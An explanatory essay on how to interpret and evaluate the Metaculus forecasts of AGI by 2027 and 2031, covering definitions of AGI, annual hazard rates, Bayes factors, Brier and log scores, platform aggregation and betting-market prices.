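# Forecasts of AGI by 2027 and 2031, and how to judge them against past predictions

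## The quoted forecasts and the terms needed to read them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines people's probabilities for future events, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Benjamin Todd made these figures widely known by quoting them in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts that he wrote in March 2025 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

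Todd compared the Metaculus figures with those of company leaders, AI researchers and two groups of superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The groups' dates for a 25% chance of AGI ranged from 2026 to the late 2040s. He concluded that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, and that none of the forecasts was reliable enough to rule it in or out.

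The forecast "25% by 2027, 50% by 2031" is now two years old. The review's text now gives Metaculus figures from February 2026, 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, although the summary table further down the page still has 2027 as the 25% date. By 6 December 2026, the 50% date on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved again, to 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

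### What the percentages mean

"25% by 2027" is a cumulative probability, meaning the chance that AGI arrives at any time up to that date. The 50% for 2031 therefore includes the 25% for 2027. The forecasters gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives between the two dates and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. The chance for each single year has to be calculated separately.

The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%. In February 2025, two months after the quoted figures, the Metaculus forecast for the same question had a lower quartile of 10 October 2026, a median of 4 April 2030 and an upper quartile of 18 April 2038. It gave a one-in-four chance of a date after April 2038 and a 1.7% chance of a date beyond 2199, so the median was not a prediction that AGI would arrive in April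 2030.

The median is three and a half years after the lower quartile, and the upper quartile is eight years after the median. Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates like this, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive far in the future.

With a tail like that, the mode, the single most likely year, can come well before the median. The best-known confusion between the two concerns *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. For one milestone, a superhuman coder, Daniel Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030, one and three years after the date in the title, according to a later forecast from the same group, the AI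 Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster gives 25% to each of 200 events and about 50 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 90 happen, 25% was too low. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. The Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that the 2027 deadline would pass without AGI, so that outcome would be little evidence against them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that AGI forecasting as a whole lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

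Single forecasts can still receive a score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

A lower score is better. If AGI has not arrived by the 2027 deadline, the 25% forecast scores 0.25² = 0.0625, and a sceptic who said 5% does better with 0.0025. If AGI arrives in time, the 25% forecast scores 0.75² = 0.5625 and the sceptic scores 0.9025. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 25% expects a score of 0.1875 from saying so, compared with 0.2275 from saying 5% and 0.25 from saying 50%.

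A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past, and the reference class is the set of past cases counted as similar. If 6 of 60 ambitious research programmes reached their goal within ten years, the base rate for that class is 10%. The hard part is choosing the class. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and a class of predictions like his would make a forecast of AGI by 2027 look rash. A class of recent forecasts about AI test scores would make it look less so. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had reached 94%.

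### Two readings of "by 2027"

"By 2027" can mean before the start of 2027 or before the end of it. For a forecast made in December 2024, the first reading leaves about two years and the second about three, so the same 25% chance covers a period about 50% longer under the second reading.

The February 2025 snapshot supports the first reading. Its lower quartile fell in October 2026 and its median in April 2030, and the next New Year's Days after those dates begin 2027 and 2031, the years Todd quoted. This is only an inference, since the forecast may have shifted a little in the two months between the snapshot and the forecast Todd quoted. If it is right, the first deadline was less than four weeks away on 6 December 2026, compared with almost thirteen months on the other reading.

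*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that a very capable kind of AI will arrive "before 2028", which can only mean by the end of 2027. "25% by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year, so the two deadlines may be a year apart. The forecasts also concern different events.

### What counts as AGI

Every forecast of this sort depends on its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. Barnett (2020) wrote the Metaculus question, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on a betting site, reproduces the criteria in full. One AI system has to meet four conditions:

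1. **Conversation.** It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. They may send text, images and audio, and their instructions are to ask hard questions that favour the human participants.
2. **Robotics.** Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
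3. **Expert questions.** On a broad question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, it scores at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
4. **Coding.** It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem.

A bundle of specialised programs does not qualify. The system should be able, for instance, to describe its progress while it builds the car. A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the assembly task.

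The question can close if someone demonstrates such a system, if its developers credibly state that it meets the conditions, or if a committee of Barnett and two AI experts decides by majority vote that it does. The official date is the day the first public description of the system appeared, which may be earlier than the day the question closes.

Because all four conditions must hold, the date depends on whichever is met last. Todd's main objection is that this makes the definition too strict on robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. A system might do remote office jobs or help with scientific research years before it can build the model car. He also thinks the definition is too lax because it includes no test of long-running independent work or new scientific insight, so a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

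The text of the criteria supports both parts of the objection. The longest task in them with a stated duration is a two-hour conversation. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses "AGI" for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, explicitly including complex projects that last months. Sarma and colleagues describe the Metaculus criteria as a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI.

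Metaculus also runs a question about an easier milestone with a nearly identical title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Its median forecast in December 2024 was 11 December 2026. This is easy to confuse with the forecast Todd quoted, which is for a different event.

Other forecasters use other definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. HLMI also has an older, looser meaning, AI that carries out most professions as well as a typical person, so readers need to check which one is meant wherever the term appears. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of specialists and superforecasters, has its own definition, which is set out in *Experts and Superforecasters Update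 Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. One is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Another is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

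| Definition | What the AI must do | Physical work? | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question | Pass tests of conversation, expert knowledge and coding | Yes, assemble a model car | One unified system, publicly described |
| HLMI | Do every task better than people | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
| LEAP panel's AGI | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Commercially available; costs at most five times as much as human labour; most panellists agree that it exists |
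| SAR | Replace all human researchers at an AI company | No | Must also automate the company's coding, within a fixed share of its computing power |
| TED-AI | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | No | May use a large technology company's resources and three months of preparation |

HLMI is the strictest of the five on breadth, since "every task" allows no exceptions and includes manual work. Changing the wording of the same survey's question from all tasks to the automation of all occupations moved the median answer from 2047 to 2116.

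The TED-AI definition requires more skill than LEAP's, because it compares the machine with top experts, while LEAP's compares it with someone better than nine in ten professionals. LEAP is stricter about other conditions, such as availability and cost. If a company built a TED-AI, kept it for internal use and paid twenty times a human salary to run it, the AI Futures Project would count the milestone as reached, but the LEAP panel, on its own criteria, should not.

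SAR covers a single line of work, so it could arrive while AI still falls short of experts in many other fields. The Metaculus definition does not fit anywhere on this scale because it requires physical work, which a TED-AI need not be able to do, and because a system could pass its four tests without being able to do a whole job.

The definitions also differ in which moment they count as the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. SAR and TED-AI use the first of these, even if the system never leaves the laboratory. Metaculus requires a public description, and LEAP requires a commercial product. The RAND review points out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can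 both be right.

The forecasts also differ in an assumption that isn't part of their definitions. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The Metaculus question has no such condition, and its users list strong regulation, a war over Taiwan and a collapse in funding among the things that could change the date. So even if the two groups agreed on every technical point, the AI Futures Project's dates should be earlier.

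### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help judge whether 25% and 50% were sensible numbers, and each tends to use its own definition. Forecasting crowds and betting markets pool many people's judgements, often using the Metaculus conditions or similar ones. Surveys collect forecasts from researchers and other specialists, using HLMI or the LEAP definition. Models extrapolate measured trends in AI performance, computing power or revenue towards milestones such as SAR and TED-AI.

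Historical priors are estimates based on how long comparable research goals have taken, made before considering AI's recent results. Scoring past forecasts is the only direct way to check the forecasters' accuracy. The scored forecasts cover many technologies over many decades, as well as recent progress in AI. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, AI progressed faster than almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected.

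## What the percentages imply year by year

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare, and to update, as yearly chances. The unit for this is the annual hazard, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the cumulative probability rises from $F_1$ to $F_2$ over $n$ years, and the hazard $h$ is the same in each of them, then

$$h = 1 - \left(\frac{1 - F_2}{1 - F_1}\right)^{1/n}$$

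The fraction is the chance that AGI does not arrive during the period, given that it has not arrived before the period starts. Taking the root gives the chance of no AGI in each year, assuming that chance is the same every year. Health economists use the same conversion. *Cost-effectiveness of comprehensive preventive measures for coal workers’ pneumoconiosis in China*, for example, uses it to turn five-year death rates into yearly ones.

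Suppose that "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and start the clock in January 2025. The first three years then have a hazard of 1 − 0.75^(1/3), or 9.1% a year. The rise from 25% to 50% takes four more years, and its hazard is 1 − (0.50/0.75)^(1/4), or 9.6% a year. So the quoted forecast amounts to a nearly steady chance of a bit over 9% a year for seven years. (Dividing 25% by three gives 8.3%, which is slightly too low, because the second and third years only matter if AGI has not already come.)

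| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year, seen from January 2025 | Chance by the end of that year, seen from January 2025 | Chance by the end of that year, if 2026 ends without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.1% | 9.1% | – |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 17.5% | – |
| 2027 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 9.1% |
| 2028 | 7.2% | 32.2% | 17.9% |
| 2029 | 6.5% | 38.8% | 25.8% |
| 2030 | 5.9% | 44.7% | 33.0% |
| 2031 | 5.3% | 50.0% | 39.4% |

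The chance that AGI arrives in a given year falls with each later year, even though the hazard barely changes, because AGI can only arrive in 2030 if it has not arrived in the five years before. With a steady hazard, the most likely year is therefore always the next one. In this reconstruction, the most likely year as of January 2025 was 2025 itself, nearly seven years before the median.

If "by 2027" means the start of the year, the hazard is 1 − 0.75^(1/2), or about 13% a year, for 2025 and 2026, and drops to 9.6% a year for the next four years. The hazards between the quartile dates in the February 2025 Metaculus snapshot also decline, from about 16% a year up to October 2026 to 11% from then to April 2030 and 8% from then to April 2038.

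### Two years without AGI

Suppose a forecaster held the table's steady hazards in January 2025 and has since learned only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026. The forecaster drops the 17.5% assigned to 2025 and 2026 and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 falls from 25% to 9%, and the chance by the end of 2031 falls from 50% to 39%. If the 9.6% hazard continues after 2031, the new median is November 2033.

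Starting from the other reading of "by 2027" gives 33% by the start of 2031, and again a median in November 2033.

This forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Their median date for AGI was seven years away in January 2025 and is still almost seven years away. With a constant hazard, the median date moves about a year later for every year that passes without AGI, so a later date is not by itself a sign that the forecaster was wrong or has lost confidence.

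Real forecasters may also revise their estimate of the hazard as years pass without AGI. Someone unsure how hard AGI is might give equal weight to a hazard of 18% a year and one of 2%, which averages 10% for the first year. After five years without AGI, the 18% hazard would seem less likely, and the forecaster's hazard for the sixth year would be 6.7%. Disagreement within a crowd has the same effect on its combined forecast, which is one reason to expect downward slopes like that of the February 2025 snapshot. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an estimate based on the history of research, makes a related adjustment for the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

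The hazard can also rise while the overall chance falls. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk, with an equal chance of being in each of the desk's eight drawers. Each drawer therefore starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, but the chance that it is in the eighth drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. AGI would follow this pattern if the list of approaches left to try were short and known. Nobody has such a list, but a forecaster who believes that current methods will either produce AGI by about 2030 or stall is reasoning in a similar way. For that forecaster, each year without AGI raises the chance that it arrives the next year and lowers the chance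 that current methods ever produce it.

So the passage of time alone should have moved the December 2024 forecast to a median of about November 2033. The Metaculus median on 6 December 2026 was 15 April 2030. At a constant hazard, a 50% chance of AGI by that date requires a chance of about 19% a year, twice the rate in the original forecast. The forecasters must have seen other evidence that they took to favour earlier AGI.

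We can estimate the strength of that evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The original hazards, carried forward to December 2026, give about a 28% chance of AGI by 15 April 2030. Going from 28% to 50% raises the odds from 0.4 to 1, a Bayes factor of about 2.5. That is fairly modest evidence for two years of AI research. It is only a rough measure of what forecasters learned, because the crowd grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 between February 2025 and December 2026, and the newcomers may just have had different opinions.

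The median also did not move steadily: by the autumn of 2025 it had moved out to October 2033, before it came back. Some of the more recent evidence came from METR, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues use METR's estimates to attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Their new range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 implies a hazard of roughly 31% to 60% a year, though for a different event and assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from others who revised their dates after the same report and from many sceptics.

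If the median date stays the same, the implied hazard rises as that date gets closer. The Metaculus median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025 and 15 April 2030 in December 2026. The first date was about five years away and the second less than three and a half, so the implied hazard rose from about 13% to 19% a year.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. If "2027" means the middle of that year, the unchanged median implies that his hazard rose from 14% to 24% a year.

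### What a hit or a miss would show

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by a deadline and a second gives it 5%. If the deadline passes without AGI, the first had given that outcome 75% and the second 95%, so the Bayes factor is 0.95/0.75, or 1.27, in favour of the second. If AGI does arrive in time, the Bayes factor is 0.25/0.05, or 5, in favour of the first. A reader who started undecided between the two should move to 56% for the second forecaster if AGI doesn't arrive, and to 83% for the first if it does. It would take seven such non-arrivals, on unrelated questions, to outweigh one arrival.

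The Brier scores of these two forecasters are just as lopsided. The sceptic's score is better by 0.06 if AGI does not arrive in the forecast period and worse by 0.34 if it does. On average, the 25% forecast scores better than the 5% forecast only if the true chance is above 15%.

Bayes factors are more closely connected to another score, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is perfect and large negative numbers are bad. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them, which is 0.24 after the miss and 1.61 after the hit. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, adds that this is the only score that respects conditional probability. Each year without AGI lowers the 25% forecaster's score by 0.096. Three such years lower it by 0.288, the same as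 a single "no" on the three-year question, so splitting the forecast into years doesn't change the total score.

It takes about 40 independent forecasts to tell whether events given a 25% chance really happen 25% of the time or only 10%. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to each of 40 unrelated events. About ten should happen if the forecaster is well calibrated, and about four if the true rate is 10%. If we treat five or fewer as a sign of overconfidence, we would wrongly flag a well-calibrated forecaster 4% of the time and catch one whose true rate is 10% in 79% of cases. NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives the standard approximation, which gives 42 forecasts for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

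It takes longer to tell which of two reasonably good forecasters is better. MacKay compares a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off with a hypothetical rival who knows the true probabilities, on evenly balanced questions. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead on Brier score after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400. MacKay himself won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002. A margin of about 0.02 would have made him almost certainly the best, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

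Luck matters more in deciding who wins a forecasting contest when there are more contestants. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), by David Aldous, simulates 300 contestants, some perfectly accurate and some with typical errors of up to 0.3. When the true probabilities are all 50%, a perfect forecaster gets the same total on 100 questions every time. Less accurate contestants' scores vary, and with many of them, a few will beat that total by luck. Hundreds of people have published dates for AGI. Whoever turns out closest will probably have made a bold, narrow forecast, and being closest will be weak evidence that they knew something.

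The 40 forecasts also have to be independent, and forecasts of AGI aren't. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029, then "by 2027", "by 2028" and "by 2029" have all failed for the same reason. Similarly, forty forecasters who all said 25% for 2027 supply only one data point between them. Forecasters can only build a track record on other questions that can be checked along the way, such as test scores or company revenues. The *AI 2027* scenario included many of these, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored its first year's predictions long before its main forecast was due. Doing well on them is still only indirect evidence about AGI itself.

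### Missed medians and forecasts that nobody can score

A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2031 also gives a 50% chance that the date will pass without it. If it does, the evidence favours a rival forecaster by at most two to one, and it reaches that ratio only if the rival had said that AGI by then was impossible.

The same limit holds for every date in a forecast. If the forecaster gave a cumulative probability $F$ that AGI would arrive by some date, its failure to arrive by then can count against them by a factor of at most $1/(1-F)$. That factor is 1.33 at the 25% date, 2 at the median, 4 at the 75% date and 10 at the 90% date. Evidence against a broad forecast therefore stays weak until the later dates in its range have passed. For the February 2025 Metaculus forecast, reaching a factor of 4 would mean waiting until its 75% date, April 2038.

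Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expects this to happen to the AI 2027 scenario in 2027. He also describes a forecast Kokotajlo held in 2026, which no single number summarizes well. It peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of AI as good as top experts by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

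The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared its old modal year with a newer kind of estimate that gives a later date, and wrongly reported the whole gap as a delay. The actual delay was smaller. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a slip of about two and a half years. Under a constant hazard, about nine months of that slip would come from the passage of time alone.

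A forecast that could never score badly is still a poor one. "AGI could come soon" gives no probability, so no outcome counts against it. A median of 2100 does imply a probability, but most of its readers won't live to see that date. Metaculus has scheduled its AGI question to close in December 2199, so a confident sceptic on that question may have to wait a very long time to be proved right.

The second half of the quoted forecast, "50% by 2031", has a similar problem. It will earn a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then, so that score alone can't show whether the forecast was good. The score is informative only beside the score of a forecast with a different probability, or as one of many.

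A forecast that fits every outcome equally well gives no evidence about whether the forecaster is worth listening to. Its Bayes factor is 1, so the forecaster's reputation should stay where it was. It is fine to change a forecast as evidence comes in, and a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard has to move the dates later as years pass without AGI. But the old versions have to stay on the record with their full ranges, and they are the ones to score.

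### Acting on a 25% chance

An event with a 25% chance probably won't happen, but it can still be worth planning for. A precaution is worth its cost when the probability of the event times the loss it would prevent is greater than that cost. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £50 million, it is worth paying for at any probability above 2%, so a forecaster who says 25% and a sceptic who says 5% should both pay for it. If it would prevent a loss of only £2 million, the threshold is 50% and neither should. Their disagreement only matters for precautions with a threshold between 5% and 25%, such as one that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent.

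80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, where the lack of a consensus would be a poor reason to board. The example is a little too easy. Staying on the ground only means missing one trip, so even a tiny chance of an explosion would justify it, whereas some proposed responses to AGI would be very expensive. The mayor in Forethought's essay is a better comparison. The mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, notices that the experts also find "no eruption" credible, and carries on as if there will certainly be no eruption. A 20% chance may or may not justify a costly evacuation, but the mayor is certainly wrong to treat it as 0%.

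Ord also argues against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, because it probably won't until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be left. He advises hedging by putting somewhat more effort into scenarios where AGI arrives early than their probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for them.

It is also worth planning for the remaining 75%. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five, so the book will probably be in time. That conclusion depends heavily on the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. At the rates in the original Metaculus forecast, a five-year project that starts in January 2027 has a 61% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. At 19% a year, the rate implied by the current median, the chance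 is about 35%.

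## Forecasting platforms, betting markets and asset prices

The quoted 25% and 50% combine the forecasts of about 1,400 people on Metaculus, but the fifty or so who had forecast most recently supplied about half the weight. On a question whose answer is a date, each person enters a whole probability distribution, built from up to five bell-shaped curves. Metaculus keeps everyone's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*th a weight that grows with its number:

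$$w_n \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

It then merges the weighted distributions into one, the Community Prediction, and publishes its median and quartiles.

Metaculus's AGI question now has about 1,900 forecasters. If all their forecasts still stand, the newest 60 carry half the weight in the median and the newest 190 carry nine tenths. A few dozen people who log in after news breaks can shift the median, and they are not a random sample of the forecasters. By December 2026, users had listed the AI Futures Project's 10 November update on the question's page as one of the factors affecting the date.

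Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. The rule has little effect on this question, which opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, because a forecast made on the first day would not lapse until 2038.

The weights ignore forecasters' skill and confidence. Until November 2024 Metaculus ran a second aggregate that weighted people by their track records, but its Brier score on questions resolved in 2021 was only 0.001 better. *Metaculus and medians* reports a complaint that users "can't size your bets", so someone with real knowledge counts no more than someone guessing. The same rule also limits how much one eccentric forecaster can distort the aggregate.

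### Rewards on a question that closes in 2199

Metaculus scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability density they gave to the date that turns out to be right, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A narrow forecast around the right date scores best. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution over all the possible dates, and the Peer score compares it with other people's forecasts. Metaculus averages both scores over the whole period the question was scheduled to be open, and counts every day after an early resolution as zero. Without those zeros, forecasters could gain by exaggerating the probability of an event when the question can only resolve early as "yes".

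This leaves few points to earn on the AGI question, because it is scheduled to stay open for 179 years. Suppose AGI arrives on 15 April 2030. Someone who had held the best possible forecast since December 2026 would have held it for 1.9% of the question's scheduled life, and would earn about 3 of a possible 183 points. The median score on questions of this type is 14.

The accuracy leaderboards don't give forecasters much incentive either. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* assigns each question to a period that contains its scheduled closing date, even if it resolves early, so a good forecast of AGI can't affect any accuracy ranking that ends before the close of 2199. Yearly medals for popular questions and comments don't reward good forecasting. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists other motives, such as a desire to be right and to contribute to a public resource, and forecasters have to rely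 on those for this question. The scoring gives them no reason to misstate their beliefs, but little reason to do much research or keep an old forecast up to date.

### The AGI question since 2020

In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away, according to Todd's review. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written around GPT-4's release in spring 2023, reports how far the median had fallen by then. Most of the later figures come from saved copies of the question page, including one from February 2026 on Longterm Wiki.

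| When | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About early 2022 | – | mid-2057 | – | The Decoder |
| About spring 2023 | – | October 2031 | – | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 26 July 2027 | 1 January 2032 | 9 April 2043 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | 10 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 18 April 2038 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | – | October 2033 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | – | Longterm Wiki |
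| Mid-2026 | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | – | Metaculus |

In December 2024, the 25% date was in July 2027 and the median was 1 January 2032, so "25% by 2027" and "50% by 2031" refer to the ends of those years, and the first deadline is 31 December 2027. The February 2025 figures seem to point to the starts of those years only because the median had moved 21 months earlier since December.

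The mid-2026 copy is undated, but it lists a question about Italy's gas stocks on 15 May 2026 as resolved, so it dates from between then and late October.

In February 2025, the forecast's lower quartile was 10 October 2026. That date passed with the question unresolved, but by December the median had returned to within eleven days of its February 2025 date.

### Should a good forecast swing like this?

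A coherent forecaster's probability for a fixed event should not move in a predictable direction. If you know that next month you will give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, you already have a reason to say 40% today. In symbols, the current probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later:

$$p_t = E[p_{t+1}]$$

A median date can drift later without breaking this rule, because forecasters give each new median knowing that AGI has not yet arrived. The small chance that AGI arrives suddenly balances the slow drift.

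The rule also limits how much a forecast should swing. Uncertainty can be measured as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. On average, the squared changes in a coherent forecast add up to the fall in its uncertainty. A 25% forecast starts with an uncertainty of 0.1875, which allows about nineteen swings of ten percentage points before the answer is known.

We can roughly test the Metaculus crowd against this by following its probability of AGI by early April 2030. If we assume a constant hazard rate where quartiles are missing, that probability was about 41% in December 2024, 50% in February 2025, 32% in October 2025, 33% in February 2026, 45% in mid-2026 and 50% in December 2026. The squared changes add up to about 0.06, but the crowd was slightly more uncertain at the end than at the start.

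Overreaction would produce this pattern. But this is only one series of six forecasts, and a coherent forecaster could produce the same pattern after receiving encouraging news, then discouraging news, then encouraging news again. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that the site's forecasts were less accurate on questions where they had moved more, although such questions may be harder.

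The biggest shift, which moved the median from 2057 to 2031, looks less strange as a change in probability than as a change in years. It raised the chance of AGI by October 2031 from about 17% to 50%, a Bayes factor of about five, which isn't absurd for a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### The easier question

Forecasts on Metaculus' question about "weakly general AI" have shifted in a similar way. The Decoder reports that its tests include solving the maths part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) from an image and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and January 2026 by the time of the article, but the question was still open after that date.

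In December 2024 the Metaculus median was 11 December 2026. It had moved to 2 May 2027 by July 2025 and to 17 October 2027 by the end of that October. Each date was a little under two years away at the time, which is consistent with a constant hazard of about 30% a year. By mid-2026 the median had moved slightly earlier, to 3 September 2027.

The 25% dates from the December 2024, July 2025 and October 2025 forecasts also passed, but these misses count as roughly one because they all concern the same event. Part of the delay may come from the tests, since AI companies have little commercial reason to make their best models finish a game from 1984.

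Forecasts on related questions don't always agree. In mid-2026, 357 Metaculus forecasters put the first superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, which should be easier to achieve than superintelligence. This mismatch suggests that nobody is keeping the answers consistent, though it is not a strict contradiction, because medians of lopsided distributions don't simply add up.

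### Betting markets

In a betting market, people can bet more money on views they hold strongly. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 15 cents suggests a chance of about 15%. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* uses play money. The other two markets below are from Kalshi, an American exchange that takes real money. Their prices appear in two listings from Solflare, a crypto wallet: *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*.

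| Market | What has to happen | Date of price | Chance implied by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | AI that can perform any human intellectual task is "created and publicly announced" | May 2026 | 3% before 2027 |
| Kalshi, on Solflare | OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" | April 2026 | 15% before 2027; 26% before 2028; 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi, on Solflare | Any company "officially announces that it has achieved" AGI | June 2026 | 64% before 2029; 71% before 2030; 73% before 2031 |

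All these prices date from before forecasts shortened in November 2026. The 64% is about twice the chance that the mid-2026 Metaculus figures imply for the same deadline, and the wording probably explains most of the gap. Kalshi's rules exclude phrases such as "near-AGI", but they do not require anyone to verify the claim. Any company can qualify with enough coverage in two of the listed news outlets, so a press release that overstates a company's progress could settle the market. OpenAI could also build AGI without calling it AGI.

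Those prices imply a yearly chance of about 33% through the end of 2028, falling to 19% in 2029 and 7% in 2030. This pattern seems odd as a belief about technology. A trader might hold such a view if they expected some company either to make the claim soon or to keep avoiding it. Thin trading in the later contracts could also produce the pattern.

The creator of Manifold's market never wrote precise criteria and has apparently left the site, so moderators will decide the outcome. One trader suggested that the price had dropped because people realised this and expected the moderators to be conservative. Another attributed the drop to fading excitement after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

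Long-dated contracts also tie up money. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within four years, and a safe account pays 4% a year. A dollar due in four years is then worth about 85 cents today. A "no" contract that pays $1 with 95% probability is worth about 81 cents, so nobody will bet against AGI unless the "yes" price is above 19 cents. Buyers of "yes" will pay only about 4 cents. Nobody has a reason to trade between 4 and 19 cents, so an old price in that range can persist. An exchange can shrink this gap by paying interest on open bets.

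Prices also depend on how much traders value the winnings. One Manifold trader reasoned that if AGI arrives "we're all done for anyways", which makes play money pointless. Traders who think this way won't pay full price for a "yes" contract, so its price will understate how likely they think AGI is.

Some of these markets have few traders. In April 2026, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question had 23 traders and an expected date of 2036, which is a mean and so is pulled later than the median by late dates. Some traders are AI models. Three instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trade on Manifold under a shared account, which commented under the 2027 market that the date was too aggressive. Metaculus excludes bots from its aggregates by default.

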